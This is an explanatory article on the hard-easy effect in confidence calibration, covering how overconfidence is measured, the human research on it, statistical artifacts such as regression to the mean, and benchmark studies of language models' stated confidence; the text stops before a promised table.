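# The hard-easy effect in language model confidence

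## What the hard-easy effect is and how it is measured

The hard-easy effect is a tendency to be overconfident on difficult questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists first described it in people who answered quiz questions and then estimated their chance of being right. Researchers have since reported it in large language models, which can state their confidence in an answer as a percentage when asked.

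Suppose a hypothetical model writes "85% confident" beside every answer. Its confidence is 10 points too low on a set of easy questions, where it gets 95% right, and 45 points too high on a set of hard questions, where it gets 40% right. This example is extreme, since people usually lower their confidence somewhat when questions get harder. The effect arises because they lower it too little.

### Confidence, calibration and error

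Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of success. A well-calibrated forecaster is right on 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence. One answer cannot show whether someone is well calibrated, and even a hundred may not be enough. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) simulated a person who says 20% when the true frequency is 35%, and 80% when it is 70%. In their preliminary results, such a person had up to a one in two chance of looking perfectly calibrated on a 100-question test.

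Researchers can measure a language model's confidence in two ways. Stated confidence is the probability of being right that the model writes in its answer. Token probability is the probability that the model's output layer gives to a possible next token (a word or a piece of one). For a multiple-choice question, the researcher takes the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescales them to add up to 1, and uses the one for the letter the model chose. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods and a problem with the second. If the model reasons in writing first and the reasoning already contains "the answer should be C", the letter C will have a token probability near 1, however likely C is to be correct.

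Two measures of error recur in this literature. Overconfidence, or the signed gap, is mean confidence minus accuracy over a set of questions, and a negative value means underconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages those gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

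ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

The invented model puts all its answers in a single bin, so its ECE is 10 points on the easy set and 45 on the hard one. ECE uses absolute values, so it doesn't show the direction of the error. A model that wrote 95% and got 85% right would also have an ECE of 10 points, although it would be overconfident and the invented model is underconfident on the easy set. Lichtenstein and colleagues noted in 1976 that none of the calibration measures then in use distinguished overconfidence from underconfidence.

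The signed gap shows the direction of the error but allows opposite errors to cancel. Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes someone who is 60% confident in half of their judgments and 100% confident in the other half, and who gets 80% right in both halves. The average signed gap is zero, but ECE detects the errors because both bins are off by 20 points.

Both measures can miss the hard-easy effect in the invented model, depending on the mix of easy and hard questions. On a test with 180 easy and 40 hard questions, the model gets 171 of the easy ones and 16 of the hard ones right, for a total of 187 out of 220, or exactly 85%. Its mean confidence is also 85%. The signed gap and the ECE are both zero, so the model is perfectly calibrated on this test by the definition above, even though its confidence gives no information about which answers are wrong. To find the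 effect, a researcher has to split the questions by difficulty and compute the signed gap for each group.

### How far confidence follows accuracy

Once the questions are split, the confidence slope measures how many points mean confidence moves when accuracy moves by one point. A slope of 1 means confidence adjusts fully to the change in accuracy, and a slope of 0 means it doesn't adjust at all. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, used this ratio for people and called it "sensitivity". They subtracted mean confidence on the hard test from mean confidence on the easy test, then divided the result by the same difference in the proportion correct.

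Michael and colleagues measure the effect with a hard-easy coefficient, the slope of a line that predicts overconfidence (confidence minus accuracy) from difficulty. If difficulty is defined as 1 minus accuracy, this coefficient can be calculated from the confidence slope. When accuracy falls by one point, confidence falls by the confidence slope, so overconfidence rises by 1 minus that slope. With other measures of difficulty, the relation is only approximate.

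Four invented models, each with 95% accuracy on the easy set and 40% on the hard set, show how the numbers behave.

| Confidence, easy / hard | Overconfidence, easy / hard | Confidence slope | Hard-easy coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% / 85% | −10 / +45 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% / 80% | −5 / +40 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 95% / 40% | 0 / 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 100% / 45% | +5 / +5 | 1 | 0 |

The second model's confidence changes by 10 points between the two sets while its accuracy changes by 55, a ratio of 10 ÷ 55, or 0.18. The last model is overconfident by the same amount on both sets, so it shows no hard-easy effect. Overall overconfidence and insensitivity to difficulty are therefore separate faults, and fixing the first may not fix the second.

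### The finding in people

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff made the effect prominent with a series of experiments published in 1977. Most of the tasks had two possible answers. Participants chose one and gave the probability, from 50% to 100%, that they were correct. Two of the tasks were close to impossible. In one, people judged whether a child's drawing came from Europe or Asia; according to Plous, they were right 53% of the time and 68% confident on average. In the other, they read market reports on 12 stocks and predicted whether each would rise or fall; they were right 47% of the time and 65% confident on average. Overconfidence shrank as accuracy rose from 50% towards 80%, and above 80% people often became underconfident.

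Lichtenstein and colleagues report results from 16 of these experiments and parts of experiments. Accuracy ran from 43% to 92%, while mean confidence ran only from 65% to 86%. The correlation between the two was 0.91, so people were good at ranking tasks by difficulty, but their confidence varied too little between tasks. Expertise did not improve calibration either. Psychology graduate students answered 50 questions on psychology and 50 on general knowledge, got 76% right on each, and were no better calibrated in their own field.

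The calibration curves stayed essentially the same when the experimenters gave a purely hard test to one new group and a purely easy test to another. They did this to check whether the pattern came from mixing easy and hard questions in one long test, where people might settle on a middling level of confidence and stay near it.

The 1980 study then compared the confidence slopes of three groups. Eight participants were experts in probability judgment, including the study's two authors. Another 15 had earlier practised with feedback on their calibration, and 12 had no training. All answered 500 questions about which of two cities was larger or farther away, or which of two events came first. On average they got 81.4% of the easy half right and 57.8% of the hard half. Untrained participants were 5.7 points overconfident overall, and the experts were 6.8 points underconfident. The average confidence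 slope was 0.37 for the untrained group, 0.30 for the trained group and 0.60 for the experts. No participant reached 0.75. Training had changed the general level of confidence without making people more sensitive to difficulty, which is the same separation between the two faults that the table shows.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected that the second fault is hard to cure because people can't judge a question's difficulty separately from how certain they feel of the answer. To correct for difficulty, someone would need to notice that they feel certain and then lower their confidence because the question is of a tricky kind.

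### Estimates that lean towards an expectation

A later explanation does without any special mental failing. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, start from a person who has just finished a quiz and does not yet know the score. She had some expectation beforehand, and she now has a gut feeling about how it went. The gut feeling is right on average but noisy, so a sensible person gives it only part of the weight. Her estimate is

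estimated score = α × prior expectation + (1 − α) × gut feeling

where α lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when the gut feeling is less reliable.

Suppose a quiz-taker expected to score 5 out of 10 and gives that expectation a weight α of 0.2. If the quiz is easy and she scored 9, her estimate is on average 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.2, which is too low. If the quiz is hard and she scored 1, it is on average 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, which is too high. In this account, the confidence slope is 1 − α and the hard-easy coefficient is α. Estimates are on average too high for scores below the prior expectation and too low for scores above it.

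Moore and Healy gave 82 participants 18 ten-question trivia quizzes each, on six topics at three levels of difficulty, and paid them for accurate estimates of their scores.

| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 |

The errors are small but in the predicted direction. Estimates rose 7.14 points from the hard to the easy quizzes, while scores rose 8.15, a slope of about 0.88. This is far above what Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found, but the two results can't be compared directly because the quizzes asked for an estimated total after ten questions, while Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked for a probability on each question.

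The estimate may be the best one the quiz-taker can make, and it looks biased only to a researcher who has the true score. Moore and Healy do not think people are perfect reasoners. Their account requires only that estimates fall somewhere between the quiz-taker's expectation and the evidence. Other psychologists have gone further and argued that much of the measured effect can appear without any error of judgment.

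Moore and Healy distinguish three kinds of overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance, believing oneself better than others, and being too certain of one's beliefs. Difficulty affects the first two in opposite ways. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others. Studies that ask for a probability on each answer, as nearly all the work on language models does, measure the first and third kinds together, because being too sure of an answer is the same as overestimating one's chance of having it right.

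### What counts as a hard question

All these measures depend on somebody deciding which questions are hard, and studies do so in quite different ways:

- Human labels: people rate the questions, and their ratings may not match what a model finds hard.
- School level: questions written for older students or later stages of education count as harder.
- Benchmark: a whole test set counts as hard or easy, usually because models score low or high on it.
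- Own accuracy: a question is hard if the person or model under test tends to get it wrong.
- Other models: a question is hard if a separate group of models tends to fail it, or if another model rates it as hard.
- Known probabilities: the researcher builds questions whose best possible success rate can be calculated in advance.

Difficulty can be measured from the tested model's own results (own-accuracy difficulty) or without them (external difficulty). The distinction matters because, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warned in 1980, sorting questions by the participants' own performance inflates the difference between easy and hard tests, and this inflation is difficult to separate from a real effect. To avoid this, they used the numbers inside each question to measure difficulty. Comparing the populations of two cities, for example, is harder when the populations are closer, so they ranked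 the 500 questions by the ratio of the larger number to the smaller and split them at the median, 1.84. Some hard-easy effect remained in all three groups.

### What it costs the person relying on the answer

People mostly want a confidence figure so that they can decide when to check an answer. In the example of 220 questions, the model that always writes 85% makes 33 mistakes, 24 of them on the 40 hard questions. Because it gives every answer the same confidence, any threshold selects either all the answers or none. A user who checks answers below 80% confidence checks nothing and misses all 33 mistakes, while a user who checks answers below 90% checks everything, including 171 easy answers that were right.

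The second model in the earlier table is more useful because it gives 90% confidence on easy questions and 80% on hard ones, so a threshold of 85% separates the two sets. But its confidence is least reliable on the hard questions, where a warning would be most useful. A user who trusts the 80% figure and is willing to act on a 75% chance will act on answers that are right only 40% of the time.

The effect also distorts comparisons between models. In the 1980 study, the trained group had the best calibration score, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff doubted that this meant much, because the test may have been close to the one difficulty level at which that group was neither overconfident nor underconfident. A benchmark's difficulty can likewise make a language model look better calibrated than it is. The model that always writes 85%, for example, has an ECE of zero on any test where it gets 85%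 right.

The hard-easy effect also appears outside trivia. *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure* found that nurses working through realistic simulated cases were overconfident on hard judgments and underconfident on easy ones. They were also worse at telling their correct judgments from their incorrect ones on harder cases.

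## Why the pattern can appear without any error of judgment

A language model can have perfectly calibrated confidence and still look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. This can happen when a researcher calls questions hard because the model failed them, since some of those failures were bad luck and lower confidence would not have been more accurate. Three other causes are difficulty the model cannot detect, the limits of the probability scale, and random error in the confidence it reports. Psychologists argued for almost two decades over how much of the human evidence these causes explain, and researchers who test language models now face the same question.

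### Luck in the results

Suppose a model has exactly a 70% chance of success on every question in a test and writes "70%" beside every answer, so its confidence is exactly right. A researcher runs the model on each question five times and uses the number of successes to decide which questions are easy.

| Passes out of 5 | Share of questions | Measured accuracy | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
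| 5 | 17% | 100% | −30 |
| 4 | 36% | 80% | −10 |
| 3 | 31% | 60% | +10 |
| 2 or fewer | 16% | 36% on average | +34 |

The confidence slope is 0 and the hard-easy coefficient is 1, even though all the questions are equally hard. If the researcher keeps the same groups but scores them on five new runs, every group averages 70% and the gaps disappear. The pattern is a regression artifact that appears because the researcher sorted the questions by a noisy measure while the other measure, in this case confidence, stayed near the average.

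Real questions do differ in difficulty, but the artifact survives. Suppose the model's true chances of success are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and it states the exact chance for each question. Measured accuracy is then the true chance plus luck. The share of its variance that comes from the true chances is its reliability:

reliability = variance of true chances ÷ (variance of true chances + variance from luck)

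For this model, the slope of confidence against measured accuracy equals the reliability, which is the share of the variance in measured accuracy that comes from differences in the true chances. The hard-easy coefficient is therefore 1 minus the reliability. The variance of the true chances is 0.0208, and luck adds a variance of 0.167 divided by the number of runs.

| Runs per question | Reliability | Hard-easy coefficient of a perfect model |
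|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

A researcher who ran each question once and sorted the questions by the results would find a coefficient of 0.89 even in a model that makes no errors of confidence.

The same thing can happen when the units are people, topics or whole tests. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, call it "linear dependency", because accuracy is used twice, once to rank the units and once to calculate the overconfidence score. They imagine four units, each with 75% confidence and a true accuracy of 75%. Chance errors of 5 points make the measured accuracies 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%. The two units with low measured accuracy look overconfident, the other two underconfident, and the correlation between accuracy and overconfidence is −1. The British Psychological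 Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* calls the same practice "double dipping" in studies that rank people by skill.

New runs remove luck only if the results can vary from run to run. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question passes either five times out of five or never, so running it again adds no information. Luck then comes from which questions were on the test. A researcher can account for this by splitting the questions on each topic in two, ranking the topics by accuracy on one half, and measuring overconfidence on the other.

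### Difficulty that the model can't detect

Suppose the model has a 90% chance of success on half the questions and a 50% chance on the other half, but has no way to tell them apart. It states 70% confidence every time and is right on 70% of its answers, so it is well calibrated overall. Someone who knows which questions are which will find it 20 points underconfident on the easy ones and 20 points overconfident on the hard ones. These gaps remain if the model answers the questions again, because the questions really do differ in difficulty.

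Whether high confidence in a wrong answer counts as an error of judgment depends on what information the model had. Quiz questions can look ordinary but have surprising answers. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) gives the example of whether New York or Rome lies farther north. The answer is Rome, and almost everyone gets it wrong. Most people have no warning that this question differs from an ordinary one about two cities, so they can't reasonably be expected to lower their confidence.

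The difficulty of other questions is clear from their wording. Guessing a stranger's age to within one year is plainly harder than guessing it to within 20, so a model that wrote "70%" for both would be making a real error by ignoring information in the question. The gap between confidence and accuracy could be the same size whether the difficulty is visible or hidden, so a researcher can't tell from confidence and accuracy alone whether the model made an error.

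### The ends of the scale

Suppose a model's reported confidence is equally likely to be 10 points above or 10 points below its true chance of success, except that it can't go below 0% or above 100%. On a question with a true chance of 50%, the reports are 40% and 60%, which average 50%. On a question with a true chance of 98%, they are 88% and 100%, which average 94%, so the model looks 4 points underconfident. With a true chance of 2%, they are 0% and 12%, which average 6%, so it looks 4 points overconfident.

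On quizzes with two options, the confidence scale usually runs from 50% to 100%, because people who feel less than 50% sure of an answer should switch to the other one. If a group gets half its answers right or fewer, its mean confidence can't be below its accuracy, and if it gets everything right, its mean confidence can't be above its accuracy. Juslin and colleagues point out that people who spread their confidence ratings evenly over this scale, regardless of the question, would show a hard-easy coefficient of 1 and switch from overconfidence to underconfidence at 75% accuracy. In real data, the switch also comes at about 75%.

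To estimate the size of the effect, they fitted a model with random reporting error to almost 40,000 responses from their own laboratory. The best-fitting error had a variance of 0.02, which means that a typical report was about 14 points from the person's underlying estimate. With this error alone, the model predicted 6 points of overconfidence on a test with 50% accuracy and 6 points of underconfidence at 100%, which corresponds to a hard-easy coefficient of 0.22.

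### Random error in the report

Random error in reported confidence doesn't always produce a hard-easy effect. Away from the ends of the scale, error that adds 10 points as often as it subtracts 10 leaves mean confidence unchanged on both easy and hard questions. The effect appears when the error pulls the average report towards the middle of the scale.

Suppose a model's internal estimates are exactly right, 90% on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, but on a quarter of each kind it reports the other figure by mistake. Its average reported confidence is then 80% on the easy questions and 60% on the hard ones. A researcher can sort these answers by difficulty or by the confidence the model reported.

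| Grouping | Group | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By difficulty | Easy questions | 80% | 90% | −10 |
| By difficulty | Hard questions | 60% | 50% | +10 |
| By confidence | Answers marked 90% | 90% | 80% | +10 |
| By confidence | Answers marked 50% | 50% | 60% | −10 |

The same answers can correctly be described in two ways. The model looks underconfident on the questions it is best at when the answers are sorted by difficulty, and overconfident on the answers it marked as most certain when they are sorted by confidence.

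Two groups of psychologists reached opposite conclusions about people's confidence without noticing that their data could be consistent. Researchers who studied how people revise their opinions averaged the stated probabilities at each level of true probability, and concluded that people are too cautious. Researchers who studied calibration computed how often people were right at each level of stated probability, and concluded that people are overconfident. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data. They then reproduced both results in a model that adds random error to people's true judgments.

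The two groupings also have different practical uses. A user who reads "90%" beside an answer wants to know how often such answers are right, which only grouping by confidence can show. If the user also knows from another source that the question is hard, grouping by difficulty shows how far to distrust the figure.

### How large the effect is for a calibrated model

A developer could calibrate this model by replacing every reported 90% with 80%, and every 50% with 60%. Each reported confidence would then match the share of answers that are right, and ECE would fall from 10 points to zero. But the hard-easy effect would grow. Mean confidence would be 75% on the easy questions and 65% on the hard ones, so the gaps between mean confidence and accuracy would increase from 10 points to 15, and the hard-easy coefficient from 0.5 to 0.75.

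There is a general formula behind this. Let A be the model's true chance of success on a question and C its confidence. If the model is calibrated, the average of A over all questions with confidence C is C itself. In any average taken over the whole test, A can therefore be replaced by C wherever it stands alone or is multiplied by C:

Cov(C, A) = mean of (C × A) − mean of C × mean of A

= mean of (C × C) − mean of C × mean of C

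= Var(C)

The confidence slope is the slope of C on A, which is the covariance divided by the variance of A:

confidence slope = Cov(C, A) ÷ Var(A) = Var(C) ÷ Var(A)

The squared correlation between confidence and the true chance comes to the same ratio:

r² = Cov(C, A)² ÷ (Var(C) × Var(A)) = Var(C) ÷ Var(A)

So a calibrated model has a confidence slope of r² and a hard-easy coefficient of 1 − r². The repaired model has a correlation of 0.5, so its coefficient is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, as above. The coefficient is 0.51 at a correlation of 0.7 and 0.19 at 0.9, and it reaches zero only if confidence follows the true chance perfectly. Moore and Healy's quiz-taker is a special case. If she gives her prior expectation the best possible weight, α, then α equals 1 − r².

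The formula also holds for measured accuracy. Luck increases the variance of measured accuracy without changing its covariance with confidence, so r² falls in proportion to the reliability. If a researcher runs each question five times, the repaired model's results have a reliability of 0.54, and its coefficient rises from 0.75 to 0.86.

Fresh runs overcorrect in this case. When the researcher sorts by one set of five runs and scores on another, the coefficient is 0.41, because the first five runs put some hard questions in the easy group and some easy ones in the hard group. Dividing 0.41 by the reliability, estimated from the correlation between the two sets of runs, recovers 0.75. A small coefficient after fresh runs can therefore mean either that luck produced most of the effect or that there were too few runs to sort the questions properly.

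The value 1 − r² is a useful benchmark for data from people. The correlation in Lichtenstein and colleagues' 16 experiments was 0.91, so calibrated participants should have shown a coefficient of about 0.17. But accuracy ranged over 49 points and confidence over only 21. If the standard deviations were in the same proportion, the confidence slope was 0.91 × 21 ÷ 49, or about 0.39, and the coefficient was about 0.61. This estimate is rough but far above 0.17. Incomplete information about difficulty can't explain so large an excess, since the participants' confidence ranked the tasks almost perfectly. The ends of the scale and the choice of questions may each account for part of it.

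A coefficient below the benchmark means that confidence varies too much, as it did in the unrepaired model, which scored 0.5 against a benchmark of 0.75. But a model can match the benchmark and still make errors of judgment. The model that always writes "70%" matches it exactly, with a slope of 0 and a coefficient of 1, even if the difficulty of every question is obvious.

### The dispute over the human evidence

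Gigerenzer and colleagues attributed the effect to how the questions are chosen. In their theory, someone who doesn't know whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants looks for a cue, such as whether a city has a team in the top German football league. When only one of two large West German cities had such a team, it was the bigger city 91% of the time. A person who has learned this pattern will choose the city with the team and feel about 91% sure. Their confidence will be right on average for pairs of cities drawn at random, but too high on a quiz made up of pairs chosen to be tricky.

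To test this, they gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz two sets of questions. One was a typical quiz of 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. The other covered all 300 pairs in a random sample of 25 large West German cities, and the students had to say which city in each pair had more inhabitants.

| Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
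| General-knowledge quiz | 66.7% | 52.9% | +13.8 |
| Random pairs of cities | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |

The researchers then picked 50 of the city questions that were as difficult as the 50 quiz questions, and the students were as overconfident on these as on the quiz questions. Their confidence had matched their accuracy almost perfectly across all 300 city questions, so the researchers had created the bias by choosing questions that many students got wrong. The main cause was difficulty that the students couldn't detect. Luck played a small part, since 80 people had answered each question and its measured accuracy was typically within 5 or 6 percentage points of the true value.

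The theory also predicts no hard-easy effect if researchers sample the hard and easy sets in the same way, and a reversed effect if they choose tricky questions for the easy set and sample the hard set at random. Gigerenzer and colleagues found examples of each in older studies. In a 1988 experiment by Keren, people recognising letters were right 63.5% of the time after a short exposure and 77.2% after a long one, and their overconfidence did not differ significantly from zero in either case. In 1987, Ronis and Yates reported that people were more overconfident about general-knowledge questions than about the results of upcoming basketball games, although they got more of the general-knowledge questions right.

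Gigerenzer and colleagues also made a weaker argument. After each block of 50 questions, the students estimated how many they had got right. On the quiz they estimated about 25 on average and scored about 26, which the researchers took as evidence that people are aware of difficulty. But on the city questions they estimated about 27 and scored about 36, so they seem to have expected a typical quiz score both times. In a second experiment, with 97 new participants, the average estimate rose more, from 52% on the quiz to 63.5% on the cities, but the average score rose from about 57% to about 75%.

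Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky gave the best-known reply in 1992. They noted that the students got 72% of the city questions right but only 53% of the quiz questions. The hard-easy effect alone would predict more overconfidence on the quiz, so the method of choosing questions might not have contributed to the difference.

Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies of two-option quizzes, comparing 95 sets of questions that researchers had chosen in the usual ways with 35 sets drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world. Mean confidence was 73% for both kinds, but accuracy was 64% on the chosen sets and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points on the chosen sets and 1 point on the random ones. They then compared only hard sets with the same accuracy, 65% on average. Overconfidence was 10 points on the chosen sets and 5 on the random ones. Difficulty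 therefore explains some of the difference, but the way researchers chose the questions also has its own effect.

They also asked how much of the hard-easy effect remains after correcting for luck and for the ends of the scale. They had the raw data to do this only for 17 random sets from their own laboratory.

| Data | Hard-easy coefficient |
|---|---|
| 95 chosen sets | 0.72 |
| 35 random sets | 0.53 |
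| 17 random sets from their laboratory | 0.63 |
| The same 17, corrected for the ends of the scale | 0.41 |
| The same 17, ranked and scored on separate questions | 0.42 |
| The same 17, with both corrections | 0.20 |

The last figure is not significantly different from zero, and Juslin and colleagues concluded that the two corrections nearly eliminate the effect. This conclusion is too strong for the data. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.47, so a substantial effect could remain, and ranking on one half of the questions can shrink a real effect as well as a false one. Juslin and colleagues also advise caution, since each correction adds assumptions.

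They also accept that part of the effect may be genuine, in the sense that some topics are truly harder and people's confidence only partly reflects this. But they doubt that a mental bias causes it. Some psychologists had proposed that people become overconfident by searching their memories for evidence for the answer they have chosen. Such a bias should operate on every test, and it would be odd if people began to search for evidence against their answers as soon as their accuracy passed 75%.

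Keren (1997) argued that enough studies had found overconfidence with randomly sampled questions to rule out a purely statistical explanation. Harvey (1997) objected that those who attribute overconfidence to random error seem to use "overconfidence" for a different phenomenon from the one psychologists had set out to explain. But Sieck and two colleagues (2007) conceded that there was little direct evidence for the biased search of memory, perhaps partly because researchers had treated overconfidence itself as the evidence.

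A parallel argument concerns skill. Low scorers on a test tend to overestimate how they compare with other people, and high scorers slightly underestimate it. Justin Kruger and David Dunning proposed in 1999 that people who lack a skill also lack the insight to see it. Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, repeated the study and found no sign that insight was responsible. Statistical regression and a general tendency for people to think they are better than average were enough to explain the pattern, and the difference between low and high scorers disappeared when they removed either one. Dunning and Kruger kept their explanation and argued for it again with three co-authors in *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008).

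The term "regression to the mean" has added to the confusion in this debate, as a post on the blog Replication Index argues. It usually means that an extreme score tends to be followed by a less extreme one because of luck. Psychologists also use it for the claim that low scorers must overestimate themselves whenever people are imperfectly aware of how they did. That claim would be true even on a test so long that luck no longer mattered.

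### How much the effect can diagnose

The most sweeping criticism is by Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*. He starts from the covariance between accuracy and overconfidence across a series of tests:

Cov(accuracy, overconfidence) = Cov(accuracy, confidence) − Var(accuracy)

A hard-easy effect exists when the confidence slope is below 1, which is always the case when confidence varies less than accuracy. People who answer at random have a slope of zero, so they show the effect, and Merkle notes that an undergraduate who rushes through a 45-minute experiment in three minutes will too. People whose confidence exactly matches their chance of being right on every question will also show it, because luck changes their score on each test but not their confidence.

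Merkle then asked how much random error people would have to add to their reports before confidence varied as much as accuracy. If the true chances are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the error needs a variance of at least 0.167, more than five times the 0.015 to 0.03 estimated from real data. The threshold also stayed far above those estimates for several other mixes of questions, including one in which people are certain of many answers and purely guessing on many others. It came close only on tests where people are nearly certain about every question, which nobody would use to study confidence. He concludes that the presence of the effect is not evidence of how good a judge is or how people form their confidence.

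This argument depends on Merkle's simplifying assumption that every test draws its questions from the same pool, so that one test is harder than another only by chance. Large benchmarks for language models differ in difficulty by far more than that. On 1,000 questions with 70% accuracy, chance typically moves the score by about 1.5 points, while two benchmarks can easily be 30 points apart. A perfectly informed model would show almost no hard-easy effect between them. The argument also concerns only whether the effect is present, not how large it is. Coefficients of 0.1 and 0.9 both count as a hard-easy effect, but models with these coefficients would serve their users very differently.

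A theory of how confidence arises can explain why the slope might fall below 1. *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* (Boundy-Singer and colleagues, 2023) treats confidence as a noisy estimate of how reliable a decision is. In this model, a person's confidence is the distance between the evidence and the point where they would switch to the other choice, divided by their own estimate of how uncertain the evidence is. If that estimate rises too little when the evidence becomes less reliable, they will be overconfident on hard decisions. The random error in this account lies in the person's assessment of their own judgment, so it is hard to class as either a pure artifact or a bias.

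Michael and colleagues apply the statistical explanation to language models. They call regression to the mean the most parsimonious account of the hard-easy effect, citing work by Erev, Krueger, Boundy-Singer and their colleagues. They reason that difficulty affects accuracy directly but confidence only imperfectly, so when accuracy falls, confidence falls less. This describes a slope of confidence against accuracy below 1 but doesn't explain its cause. The effect is an illusion if the cause is luck, but if the model could have detected the difficulty, it has a defect that training might repair.

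At least one experiment with people makes luck an unlikely explanation. In *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2017) had 410 participants solve anagrams at rising levels of difficulty set in advance. After a one-minute demonstration, and before attempting any level, participants estimated their chance of passing each one. They were underconfident about the easy level and overconfident about the harder ones. The researchers explain this with a theory in which people reason sensibly but are unsure of their own ability, and their doubts push their estimates away from what they first believed.

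### Tests that separate the explanations

A researcher can narrow down the cause of a gap between easy and hard questions by sorting the questions with one set of runs and scoring them on another, by measuring difficulty with something other than the tested model, or by using questions whose text gives their difficulty.

| Cause of the gap | Fresh runs for scoring | External difficulty | Difficulty stated in the question |
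|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in the results | Gap disappears | Gap disappears | Gap disappears |
| Difficulty the model can't detect | Gap remains | Gap remains | Cannot arise |
| Ends of the scale | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Random error in the report | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Failure to adjust confidence | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains |

Fresh runs are easy to get from a language model, which can answer the same question many times without remembering it. Psychologists can rarely get such runs from people. External measures of difficulty also keep out the tested model's luck, but they may bring in trick questions. Benchmark designers who keep only the questions that existing models fail are doing what Gigerenzer and colleagues accused quiz writers of doing, and a new model may be overconfident on such a benchmark even if its confidence matches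 its accuracy on ordinary questions.

Questions with a stated difficulty give the strongest evidence, because the model has what it needs to adjust its confidence. Michael and colleagues built their lifespan questions for this purpose. Each question specifies how close the model's guess must be, and public mortality tables give the true chance of success.

The last two causes in the table before real failure need separate checks. To rule out an effect from the ends of the scale, a researcher can use questions that the model's true chance of answering correctly places well inside the scale. To check for random error in the report, they can ask the model many times for its confidence in the same answer and average the results. In the example where a slip swaps 90% and 50% on a quarter of the questions, if the slips vary from one request to the next, the averages would settle at 80% for every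 easy question and 60% for every hard one. Each average is still 10 points off, but the two kinds of question are perfectly separated, so the model had the information and a simple rescaling would correct its reports. If the averages were the same for easy and hard questions, rescaling could not separate them.

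## Stated confidence compared across easy and hard benchmarks

The simplest way to look for the hard-easy effect in language models is to compare a model's confidence on easy and hard benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions on which developers report scores. A researcher asks the model for an answer and a confidence figure on every question, then compares the signed gap between confidence and accuracy across the benchmarks. Models are consistently more overconfident on the harder benchmark, but results are mixed on whether they are underconfident on the easier one. The benchmarks also differ in subject, format and wording, not just difficulty.

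### From school questions to expert ones

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested three models from early 2024 on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The high school and college questions came from MMLU, a large benchmark of exam questions. The expert questions came from GPQA, whose question writers hold doctorates or are studying for them. With the usual prompt, the model answers each question and reports its confidence in the same reply. The table averages the three subjects at each level.

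| Model | High school: accuracy / ECE | College: accuracy / ECE | Expert: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% / 12 | 74% / 20 | 49% / 37 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 66% / 25 | 64% / 26 | 36% / 49 |
| Llama-3-70B | 72% / 17 | 66% / 21 | 40% / 43 |

School level is only a loose external measure of difficulty. Claude 3 Sonnet got 49% of the high school physics questions right and 52% of the college ones. Calibration error followed accuracy more closely than it followed school level. GPT-4o had an ECE of 20.6 points on high school physics, where it got 72% right, and 20.1 points on expert biology, where it got 69% right. One would expect this if its confidence hardly changed from set to set.

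For four other models, Xu and colleagues report mean confidence, which shows whether the models were overconfident or underconfident. Llama 3.2 90B got 65% of the high school physics questions right with 92% confidence, and 40% of the expert ones with 83% confidence. Its accuracy fell by 25 points and its confidence by 9, a confidence slope of 0.36. GPT-4o's slope on the same two levels was probably flatter. If all its calibration error on physics was overconfidence, its confidence fell from about 93% to 87% while its accuracy fell by 29 points, a slope of about 0.2.

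Xu and colleagues conclude that models are less sensitive to difficulty than people are. Their human data come from Moore and Healy's quiz-takers, who estimated total scores. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's untrained participants are a closer match because, like the models, they gave a probability for each question. Those participants had a slope of 0.37. Llama 3.2 90B's slope looks similar, and only GPT-4o's looks flatter.

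### Asking about confidence separately

Xu and colleagues compared five existing ways of measuring a model's confidence. They used the usual prompt, asked for several best guesses with a probability for each, combined the stated confidence from three sampled answers, and had the model answer ten questions and then estimate how many it got right. The fifth method, token probabilities, did about as well as the best-guesses prompt, but they report it only for Llama.

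Their own method, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, uses two separate prompts. In one, the model gets ten questions and gives only the letters of its answers. In the other, it gets the same ten questions and estimates, without answering any, how many it can answer correctly, from 0 to 10. The table gives each method's ECE, averaged over the nine sets.

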